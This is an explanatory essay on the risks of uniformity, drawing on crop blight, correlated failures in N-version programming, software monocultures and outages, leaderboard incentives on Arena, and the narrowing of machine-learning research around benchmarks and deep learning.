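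Less disease may not explain the whole increase in yield. ECHOcommunity, an information service for people in agricultural development, notes that the tall variety may also have caught more light among shorter neighbours. Some other combinations of varieties failed to control blast. The method also suited the local farmers, who harvested by hand and could easily keep the two kinds of grain apart.

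Fang, Zhou and colleagues found in *Optimizing Cultivation Patterns for Rice Blast Control* that the best mixtures had 12 to 19 resistant plants for every susceptible one. The Yunnan results therefore show that a resistant majority can protect a susceptible minority. Mixing two varieties susceptible to the same strain would not have had this effect, however different they were otherwise.

*Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 102 studies of crops, animals and other hosts. In the crop experiments, mixtures had on average about half as much disease as single varieties. In experiments on other hosts, diversity reduced parasitism by about 20%. Surveys of natural populations showed no overall relationship between diversity and parasitism, with a correlation of −0.03. Gibson and Nguyen suggest that parasites sometimes keep wild populations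 diverse by attacking the most common types, which would hide any protective effect in a survey.

Mixtures that halve a disease raise yields by much less. Earlier reviews that Gibson and Nguyen cite found an average yield advantage of only 2% to 4%, although it is larger where disease is common. A review of 11 studies of stem rust in wheat found 28% less disease in mixtures on average, but some mixtures had more disease than single varieties. A farmer who gives up a uniform, high-yielding variety for a mixture may therefore gain little in a year with little disease.

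Researchers disagree about which parasites genetic diversity in hosts protects against. *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems* (Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King, 2019) analysed 23 studies from outside farming and found protection regardless of how many host species a parasite could infect. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (Paplauskas, 2026) pooled their data with Gibson and Nguyen's, leaving out plants. In this larger set of 211 comparisons, protection was statistically significant only against specialists (parasites that infect a single host species). The estimates for generalists also pointed towards protection but were too uncertain to establish it. The result for specialists makes biological sense because a parasite that depends on a close genetic match has more trouble spreading through a varied population.

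### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

A shared weakness arises in AI development much as it does in breeding, when a few high scorers pass on flaws that the scores miss. A language model that hundreds of companies adapt for their own products is in a position similar to Chief's. The corn blight also shows that products that look different can still depend on one vulnerable component.

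The analogy with crops does not extend to how failures spread. Blight spreads from plant to plant, so resistant plants protect their neighbours and a mixed field has less disease in total. A model that misreads a document does not usually cause other models to misread theirs. If a country replaced its most popular model with ten different models that were just as accurate, the total number of mistakes would stay about the same, but fewer people would get the same wrong answer from every model they tried. To reduce the total, someone would have to compare the models' answers.

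We therefore can't estimate from the crop trials how much a more varied set of models would help. The trials measure a fall in the average amount of disease, whereas the main benefit we expect from varied models is a lower risk that they all fail at once. Paplauskas did examine whether diversity makes outbreaks less variable relative to their average size, and found no overall effect.

Ordinary users also differ from parasites in that they do not evolve to exploit a model's weaknesses. Race T spread quickly because one new toxin worked on most of the country's corn. Deliberate attackers resemble parasites more closely, since a trick that defeats one copy of a model will usually defeat the others. Computer worms exploit identical software in a similar way.

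Fixing a model can be much faster than replacing a crop. The corn industry had to grow new seed, while a developer can switch all of a model's online users to a corrected version at once. But someone has to notice the problem first. The blight was visible from the roadside, whereas Chief's mutation went unidentified for about fifty years because each lost calf looked like an ordinary failed pregnancy.

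## Why separately built software fails together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers in the 1970s hoped that the versions would fail on different inputs because they shared no code. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

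### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of this idea. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a version of the same program, part of an anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million further inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted reference program. They counted any difference as a failure.

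Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

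About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. This oversight made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those tests. But versions that share a mistake do not always fail on the same tests. The cosine fault caused 71 to 206 failures in each affected version but made versions fail together on only eight tests.

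A shared teacher cannot explain the pattern, because each common fault found in the preliminary analysis appeared in versions from both universities. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had co-proposed N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not used the method properly. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, where the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance included only one identical pair.

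In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argue that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different mistakes can make programs fail on the same input. They add that the Los Angeles specification prescribed the algorithms in detail, leaving the teams little room to differ. Their account is partisan, but the distinction between faults and failures is sound. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, also found that the programs did not fail independently.

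N-version programming can still improve reliability despite this result. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that the three-version systems that can be built from Knight and Leveson's programs were on average about ten times as reliable as the single programs. Some of these systems, however, were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

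The dispute mattered because aircraft makers were already using the method. Airbus ran two different programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310 and disconnected the system if their outputs differed. American regulators require critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Showing this directly with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, by the formula that Littlewood and colleagues use. Testing two versions separately and multiplying their failure rates would take less time, but it assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at such low failure rates.

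### Why independent work does not produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate teams should be expected to fail together. Imagine all the programs that teams might write to a given specification, and let θ be the proportion of them that fail on a particular input. Two teams that work separately are like two random draws from this collection. On that input, both of their programs fail with probability θ × θ, or θ². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet gives

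P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The term (E[θ])² is what the joint failure rate would be if the programs failed independently. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the programs will then fail together more often than that, even if the teams have no contact.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that 99% of inputs defeat one program in a thousand (θ = 0.001) and the other 1% defeat nine programs in ten (θ = 0.901). Then

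E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.901 = 0.01

E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.901² ≈ 0.0081.

An average program fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs, but they both fail on about 0.81%, 81 times as often. When one program fails, the other has an 81% chance of failing too, because the first failure is strong evidence that the input is hard.

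Voting barely helps in this example. A majority of three versions fails on 0.97% of inputs, compared with 1% for a single version. Adding more versions makes the vote slightly worse, because most versions get the hard inputs wrong and a larger vote is therefore more likely to be wrong on them.

Eckhardt and Lee also analysed a much milder case, in which no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail and the average program fails on one input in 5,000. If five versions failed independently, their vote would be wrong on fewer than one input in a billion, but the model gives a rate of 17 in a billion.

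The model does not explain why an input is hard. The cause might be the problem itself or the way programmers learn to approach it. Littlewood and colleagues stress that θ depends on the development process, so a different way of working could make different inputs hard. Researchers who compare AI models face the same ambiguity when they decide how to treat item difficulty.

### Deliberately different methods

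Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Let θ_A be the proportion of programs written with method A that fail on an input, and θ_B the proportion for method B. The probability that one program of each kind fails is then

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

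The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If the methods in the earlier example each still have trouble with 1% of inputs, but a different 1%, both programs fail together on only about 0.0019% of inputs. The table compares this with the other cases, including two copies of one program, which always fail together.

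| Two programs that each fail on 1% of inputs | Both fail on |
|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1% |
| Separate teams, same hard inputs | 0.81% |
| Independent failures | 0.01% |
| Different methods, different hard inputs | 0.0019% |

Real methods seldom complement each other this well. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data, and a negative one only in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, accepts that results better than independence may be very rare. But he points out that the worst case is complete overlap in failures, so a second method of equal quality should still help a system that fails only when all its versions do. This does not hold for majority voting, where mixing methods can make the system less reliable.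 A second method that is much less reliable than the first can also cancel the benefit of diversity.

AI can now write programs cheaply, so researchers can test which differences between programs make them less likely to fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems in five programming languages. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style.

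*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Shape of Code broke down the same results by programming language and found 424 to 426 inputs with joint failures in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. At least 416 of the 429 inputs must therefore have caused joint failures in all three languages, so the choice of language had little effect on which inputs caused them.

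### A specification that every team shares

The teams in these experiments always shared a specification. Knight and Leveson did not think theirs was at fault. An earlier project had already exposed its ambiguities, and they attributed the mistakes they described to a poor grasp of geometry and numerical analysis. Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to their agents and traced most of the errors to parts of it that were particularly hard or ambiguous. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a precise passage can still describe something that most readers will get wrong.

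Voting reduced the average number of failures in the agents' programs from 387 per million inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But voting cannot correct an error in a specification that every team follows. Boeing decided against using different software versions for its 777 aircraft because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing considered an important defence against such errors.

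A benchmark works much like a shared specification, so laboratories that exchange no code can still neglect the same cases, such as crossed sevens when a test of handwritten digits contains none. If the answer key contains a mistake, every developer scores higher by reproducing it.

Progress on the benchmark can then make the remaining failures more correlated. In the example where 1% of inputs are hard, if the benchmark covers only the other 99% and developers eliminate every failure on those inputs, the average failure rate falls from 1% to 0.9%, while joint failures stay at 0.81%. The chance that a second program fails when the first one does rises from 81% to 90%. The second program is then less useful as a check on the first, even though neither has become less reliable.

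Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may catch one-off mistakes more easily than mistakes shared between programs. They cite a 1988 study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. People who write tests may well overlook the same cases as people who write programs. Littlewood, however, found little hard evidence on whether the proportion of shared failures rises as components become more reliable.

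### Millions of machines running the same code

Most software users run copies of the same program rather than running several versions and taking a vote, so a failure on one machine can occur on all the others that meet the same conditions. In September 2003, weeks after the Blaster worm spread through Windows computers, Dan Geer and six other security experts published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They argued that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture in which a single attack could disable most of the world's computers. Geer lost his job at a security company that counted Microsoft among its clients. Critics noted that the report's publisher was a trade association that included Microsoft's competitors.

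Schneider and Birman made a more substantial objection in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). Many attacks exploit badly configured machines, and experts can secure one standard configuration more thoroughly than dozens of different ones. For attacks that exploit programming flaws, Schneider and Birman recommended automated diversity, such as having each machine arrange its memory differently. Users still run the same program, but an attack written for one copy may not work on another.

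Different operating systems do offer some protection. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (2014), examined 18 years of reported vulnerabilities in 11 systems and found that several combinations had few in common. Systems from the same family, such as successive versions of Windows, shared many more. Because the study covered only reported vulnerabilities, it cannot show how many undiscovered ones the systems share.

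On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update referred to a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20, and machines that loaded it crashed, while Macs and Linux computers kept running. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. This small share caused so much disruption because it included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

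A flaw in a widely shared component does not always lead to disaster. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI models, The Next Web reported. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation. The restrictions and quick patching may have prevented mass exploitation, so the episode is weak evidence that depending on a widely shared component is safe.

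These cases involve a shared component, whereas Knight and Leveson's students shared a way of thinking. A company can list the machines that run CrowdStrike or PHP, and one corrected version will fix them all. A list of components would not have revealed that four students had made the same mistake about cosines, and each program had to be repaired separately. Two AI products may share a component, such as an underlying model, but two models trained separately for the same benchmark are more like the students' programs.

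### What diversity costs

Using several different programs means writing and maintaining each one. According to Littlewood and colleagues, coding costs rise with every version and coordination becomes harder, although comparing the versions can make testing cheaper. A fair comparison is between several versions and a single program that receives the whole budget. Additional testing of the single program brings steadily smaller gains, which at some point favours writing a second version, but few experiments have compared the two strategies directly.

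Diversity can also give attackers more ways in. Suppose two operating systems each have a 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use, and the flaws are unrelated. A company that uses only one system has a 10% chance of a break-in, which could reach every machine. If it uses both, the chance of a break-in somewhere rises to 19%, but the chance that every machine is vulnerable falls to 1%. Using both makes sense if the company mainly fears a total shutdown, but not if a single stolen customer database would be just as damaging.

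A mistake common to several programs also takes longer to patch, because each program needs its own fix, and attackers can exploit whichever is patched last. A single program with automatic updates can be patched much faster, but CrowdStrike's faulty update spread the same way. Sending an update to a small group of machines first, while the rest stay on the old version for a few hours or days, limits this risk with little downside. CrowdStrike has done this more widely since the outage.

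## What shared leaderboards reward developers for

Selecting models by score can make them less diverse even if nobody intends it. Developers also know how a leaderboard ranks models before they decide what to build, so they can aim for a high rank. Whether this makes their models more alike depends on what raises a model's rank.

Users benefit from models with different strengths if they can pick a suitable one for each job. Donahue and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* that Arena's Max system, which combines many models in this way, outranks every individual model. They ask whether developers who compete for winrate have any reason to build models that complement one another.

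### A model of competition for winrate

Donahue and Raghavan assume a fixed list of tasks, such as coding or translation. Each model has a value v on each task, which represents how good its answers are. Users tend to choose the best model for a task but sometimes make mistakes. The probability that they choose model m is

P(m) = exp(v_m/β) / Σ exp(v_j/β),

where the sum runs over all available models. This is the Bradley–Terry rule, which Arena also uses to convert votes into ratings. The choice temperature β measures how error-prone users are. When it is close to zero they nearly always choose the best model, and when it is very high they choose at random.

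Developers want the highest average winrate across tasks. User welfare is the expected value of the answers users choose. Donahue and Raghavan compare winrate with what they call weighted winrate, which multiplies the probability that users choose a model by the value of its answer.

Suppose an incumbent model has a value of 1 on task A and 0 on task B. A new developer has one unit of value to divide between the tasks, and β is 0.5. The table shows averages over the two tasks.

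| How the entrant uses its unit | Winrate | Weighted winrate | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A, copying the incumbent | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Half on each task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| All on B | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

The entrant's winrate is one half however it divides the unit, because it loses on one task whatever it gains on the other. A developer who wants a high winrate therefore has no reason to prefer specialising over copying the incumbent, or the reverse, even though the choice matters to users, who get nothing new from a copy. Weighted winrate gives the developer a reason to specialise in B.

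### When a new model should resemble the field

Indifference is weaker than a reason to homogenise. For that, Donahue and Raghavan need the entrant to be strong. They prove that an entrant maximises its winrate by making it equal on every task if its total value V satisfies

V ≥ 2Tβ × max log Σ exp(v_j/β),

where T is the number of tasks, the sum runs over the incumbents, and the maximum is taken over tasks. With a single incumbent, the condition reduces to V being at least 2T times the incumbent's best value on any task. In the example, that is four units.

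An entrant with four units maximises its average winrate by putting 2.5 on A and 1.5 on B. It then beats the incumbent by 1.5 on both tasks and wins about 95% of the time. In effect, it copies the incumbent's profile of strengths at a higher level. Putting all four units into B would cut its average winrate to 56% but raise user welfare from 1.93 to 2.44. An entrant maximising weighted winrate would choose B. Donahue and Raghavan prove that whenever their condition holds, weighted winrate produces strictly higher welfare than winrate.

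The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In this two-task example, equalising winrates is the best strategy once the entrant has more than one unit. Below one unit, the entrant does better concentrating on one task, since it cannot compete on both. Donahue and Raghavan prove a similar result for weak entrants in general, so winrate encourages some developers to specialise.

Here, to "homogenise" means to equalise winrates across tasks. An entrant facing several incumbents with different strengths becomes an all-rounder that matches the combined strength of the field, and it need not resemble any one of them. The general guarantee also requires the entrant to have far more total value than a typical rival, but Arena's leading chat models are much more closely matched. The top ten span about 30 points on a standard chess rating scale, so the first beats the tenth only about 54%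 of the time.

### Improving a model that already exists

In the second part of the paper, two developers each make a small improvement to an existing model. If users choose a model with probability p on some task, a small increase in its value raises its winrate there in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The same formula applies to the rival, whose probability is 1 − p, so both developers prefer to improve on the task where they are most evenly matched.

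Users benefit more when developers improve on different tasks. Suppose two models are equally good at task A, but one wins 90% of the time on task B. If both developers add a small amount of value on A, total user welfare rises by that amount. If the leader on B improves there while its rival improves on A, welfare rises by about 1.6 times as much. A small improvement by the rival on B would make users worse off, because more of them would choose the second-best answer over the best one. In an example from the paper, a weak model improves from 1 to 4 while the stronger model stays at 5, and the value users receive drops from about 4.9 to 4.7.

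This result is about where developers direct their effort. If both developers improve equally on the same task, they miss a chance to make their models more different, but the models don't become more alike because the gap between them stays the same.

Weighted winrate leads the two developers to work on different tasks if their models are already specialised enough. It can still do worse than winrate, but only when one developer is so far behind on both tasks that any improvement it makes harms users. It also requires users to rate how good an answer is. Donahue and Raghavan acknowledge that people are often bad at this, which is why leaderboards only have them pick a winner.

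### A test with benchmark scores

Donahue and Raghavan tested whether the results hold with more realistic numbers from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark that scores models out of ten on 13 conversational tasks. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which beat the other models on nearly every task and would have made choosing between models trivial. They then had an imaginary entrant with 120 points compete against the three weakest remaining models.

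To maximise winrate, the entrant scored full marks on seven of the 13 tasks, between 6.06 and 9.2 on five others, and 9.88 on the last. To maximise weighted winrate, it scored full marks on 12 tasks and zero on one. Specialising meant giving up only one task because the cap of ten points per task stopped the entrant from concentrating its value further. The two incentives differ, but much less than in the uncapped theory.

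In comparisons of every pair of models, weighted winrate never did worse for users than winrate when improvements were small. These tests apply the theoretical model's assumptions to real scores, so they do not show that real developers behave as it assumes. The conclusion also depends on how a theoretical model represents the cost of improvement, since Raman and colleagues' leaderboard game leaves room for specialists.

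### Markets that reward being different

Many people use AI to make things that compete with one another, such as advertisements or stories. An advertisement that looks like everyone else's is a waste of money, so advertisers have a reason to use a different tool from their rivals. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) analyses this pressure against homogenisation.

In Raghavan's model, each producer uses an AI tool to make one of many types of content, and producers who make the same type reduce one another's earnings. Suppose two producers can each make a type worth 3 or a type worth 2, and split the value if they choose the same one. A producer without a rival would always choose the type worth 3. With a rival, each chooses it 80% of the time in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Society would do best if each chose it 60% of the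 time. Raghavan proves that this pattern is general. More competitors or a higher penalty for similarity make content more varied, but never more varied than is best for society.

Raghavan tested the idea with Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and begins with a given letter. A valid answer normally scores only if nobody else gives it, but in his main experiments, players who gave the same answer shared the point. Six small language models answered 25 prompts, and a seventh judged whether the answers were valid. Players could choose how random their model's answers were.

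With a single player, Llama 3.1 was the best model, giving a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi 3.5. But Phi 3.5 did better once there were enough players, and when players could choose between the two, a clear majority picked it. Llama 3.1 usually had one good answer, and when Raghavan raised its randomness, much of the added variety was wrong answers. Phi 3.5 had more valid answers to draw on. A benchmark that tests each model alone would have ranked Llama 3.1 above Phi 3.5, which is the wrong order for this market.

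In every pair of models tested, both kept some users when there were enough players. Even Llama 3.2 kept some, though it earned less than Llama 3.1 at every level of competition. A second experiment, with four image generators making app icons, gave similar results. The generator whose icons were closest to the originals on average did not capture the whole market, and the icons became more varied as more producers took part.

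Raghavan concludes that competition may push developers towards more diverse models. This should apply where users lose by resembling one another, as in advertising. Competition gives developers much less reason to differ on tasks such as translating a contract, where a customer loses nothing if a competitor gets the same translation. Arena is closer to the second case, because its voters don't reward a model for differing from the hundreds of models they aren't shown. Raghavan suggests that showing voters more than two answers might help distinctive models, because similar ones would split the vote.

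### More competitors without more variety

Many people use AI through a platform, such as the design service Canva, that decides which models to offer. In Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), *Market Games for Generative Models*, platforms choose from a pool of models and users go to whichever platform serves them best. One example has two platforms and two equally large groups of users. One platform offers a model that scores 0.90 with the first group, and the other offers a model that scores 0.80 with the second, so average welfare is 0.85. When a third model that does well with both groups becomes available, both platforms switch to it and average welfare falls to 0.84.

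The loss is tiny, but the example shows that having more models to choose from can lead to fewer being used. Wei and colleagues also show that if one group of users is large enough, all the platforms do best by offering that group's favourite model.

Their experiment with image generators was more encouraging. When they added models to the pool available to three platforms, variety rose if the new model was distinctive but fell if it was a close substitute for the leader. When they added platforms instead, both variety and user welfare rose. The theory therefore shows that more competition does not always bring diversity, but it does not show how often competition fails to do so.

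A leaderboard can also hide demand for a distinctive model. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues describe a population in which 60% rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry rule puts f last, although 40% of people like it best. A second population in the paper produces the same result in every pairwise comparison, and therefore the same ranking, but f is nobody's favourite. A developer looking at the ranking could not tell whether f is the favourite of a large minority or of nobody, and would have little reason to build another model like it.

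### What developers have done on Arena

Singh and colleagues measured what developers gain by testing several versions of a model privately on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena's operators disputed how much this matters. They attributed the gap between the identical copies to ordinary noise because the copies' margins of error overlap. Singh and colleagues had also simulated the benefit of private testing, but they describe it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The operators objected that the size of the effect came from an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. They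 estimated a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes arrive. They also said that any developer may test privately, and promised that if a model was chosen from more than ten private versions, they would mark its score as provisional until enough new votes had come in.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the audit's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. The operators' argument is convincing for identical copies, because a lucky score does not last. It is less relevant when the versions really differ, because a developer who picks the highest scorer then gets a model that voters do prefer, and that advantage lasts. LMArena regards this as a benefit of testing. But if several companies each choose among many versions by the same voters' taste, the models they release could become more alike. Neither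 side measured whether that happened. The blogger Simon Willison criticised the operators for ignoring the related point that keeping the losing scores secret encourages companies to game the ranking.

Developers can also train on the prompts voters submit. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 41 fully open-source models together received less than a tenth. Training on past prompts is useful, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month.

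To estimate how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of that data in the final stage of training. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and another AI model judged the responses.

| Arena data in training | Winrate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
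| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The winrate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly. Arena's operators replied that ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, is not Arena. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for one trained on similar prompts. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can move a model towards what the judge prefers. It used only one starting model, so it doesn't show that two different models trained on the data would become more alike.

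The best-known case of tailoring a model to voters is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place on Arena in April 2025. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one Meta released to the public. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, describes the model answering a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It blames this on voters who favour answers that look impressive.

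This is weak evidence that answer styles have converged. Surge AI has a commercial interest in criticising free public votes, and the anecdote concerns one model. Meta also kept the tailored version separate from the model that people could download, so we can infer little about the downloadable model from the tailored version's chatty style on Arena. A proper test would compare the length and formatting of many companies' answers before and after Arena became influential, and would include developers who gave it little attention.

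## Whether research methods have narrowed

Decades of published papers record what AI researchers built and which datasets they used, which makes a before-and-after comparison of research methods possible. The papers show a large shift towards one research approach after 2012. They provide less clear evidence on whether the field as a whole became narrower, and weak evidence on how much of the change benchmarks caused.

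### How shared tests became the rule

Benchmarks date from the late 1950s but became popular only in the late 1980s, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Until then DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on interviews, archives and publication counts, describes programme managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work and relied partly on how nervous a speaker seemed.

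In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would use their programs to transcribe recordings that were new to the programs, the team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, another manager, ran the first contest in 1987. A statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. BBN's model won decisively the following year, when five more teams took part.

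Freiesleben and Zezulka credit DARPA's authority and money with making this format the norm. Shared tests also spread without DARPA. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts how David Aha, then a graduate student, set up a repository at the University of California, Irvine, from which anyone could download datasets. Koch and Peterson write that a record score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for getting a paper into the main machine-learning conferences.

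Benchmarks did not narrow the field at once, and coexisted with varied methods for about 25 years. Through the 1990s and 2000s researchers worked on decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines, neural networks and other methods. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety partly to scarce data and slow computers, which kept the methods' scores about equal, and partly to reviewers and theorists who cared about more than accuracy. For example, many papers included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so favours methods that need little data.

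### Concentration on a few datasets

An earlier paper by Koch, Denton and colleagues, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), measured how researchers use the tests themselves. It took its data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. The main analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as image generation and sentiment analysis.

For each task, the researchers calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero if papers use all of a task's datasets equally often and one if they all use the same dataset. After adjusting for each task's size and age, they found that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The median task had reached 0.60 by 2020. For comparison, they cite a figure of 0.63 for incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's data.

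Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset uses. Researchers also relied heavily on datasets made for other tasks, and only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their models on a dataset made for that task.

The trend was weaker in language research, and in some versions of the analysis concentration there did not rise at all. This exception matters because the data stop in 2020, and language models have since become the centre of the field.

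The Gini coefficient can also rise without researchers abandoning any datasets. Suppose a task has four datasets with 40 uses each, which gives a coefficient of zero. If researchers create four more and use each of them once, the coefficient rises to 0.54, even though the old datasets are as popular as before. Something like this may have happened, since Koch and colleagues found that for most tasks, researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed from other tasks, but used the new ones less.

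ImageNet dates from 2009, and *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) found 876 datasets with "imagenet" in their names on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. This shows how long a popular dataset can last, but a single count cannot show whether reliance on it is growing or shrinking.

If most researchers use the same few datasets, methods that happen to suit those datasets gain an advantage across the field. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that a method's apparent superiority often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method itself. The dataset counts show that the selection pressure on methods became more uniform, but they don't show whether the methods did too.

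### One approach overtakes the others

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design closely resembled a network from 1989. The main difference was that its developers trained it on graphics processors, which let them use 60 million parameters, compared with about 10,000 in the older network. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the shift to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

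Koch and Peterson estimated how often researchers published on different machine-learning methods between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while work on the alternatives stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", meaning a field devoted to building ever larger neural networks. In the terms introduced earlier, this is homogenisation at the level of research approach, and it does not imply that everyone depends on one model.

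Koch and Peterson write that the other methods "effectively faded away", but a flat number of papers is a decline only relative to a growing field. If the alternatives produce 1,000 papers a year while deep learning grows from 500 to 9,000, their share falls from two thirds to a tenth even though their output is unchanged. As in animal breeding, a rare variant can spread again as long as it has not disappeared. On these figures, the older methods had become less prominent by 2018 but had not disappeared.

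Benchmarks are only part of Koch and Peterson's explanation. When publication depends on record accuracy, they argue, the safest choice is to make a small improvement to the current best method. They also point out that the other methods could not make nearly as much use of graphics processors and large datasets. Google and Facebook, which had plenty of both, then replaced the government as the main influence on research. An anonymous principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, whereas intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

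*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large networks excel at it. These networks are also hard to understand, so people have trouble judging them in any other way and rely on benchmarks even more. This is plausible, but the history of one field cannot show how much deep learning would have spread without benchmarks.

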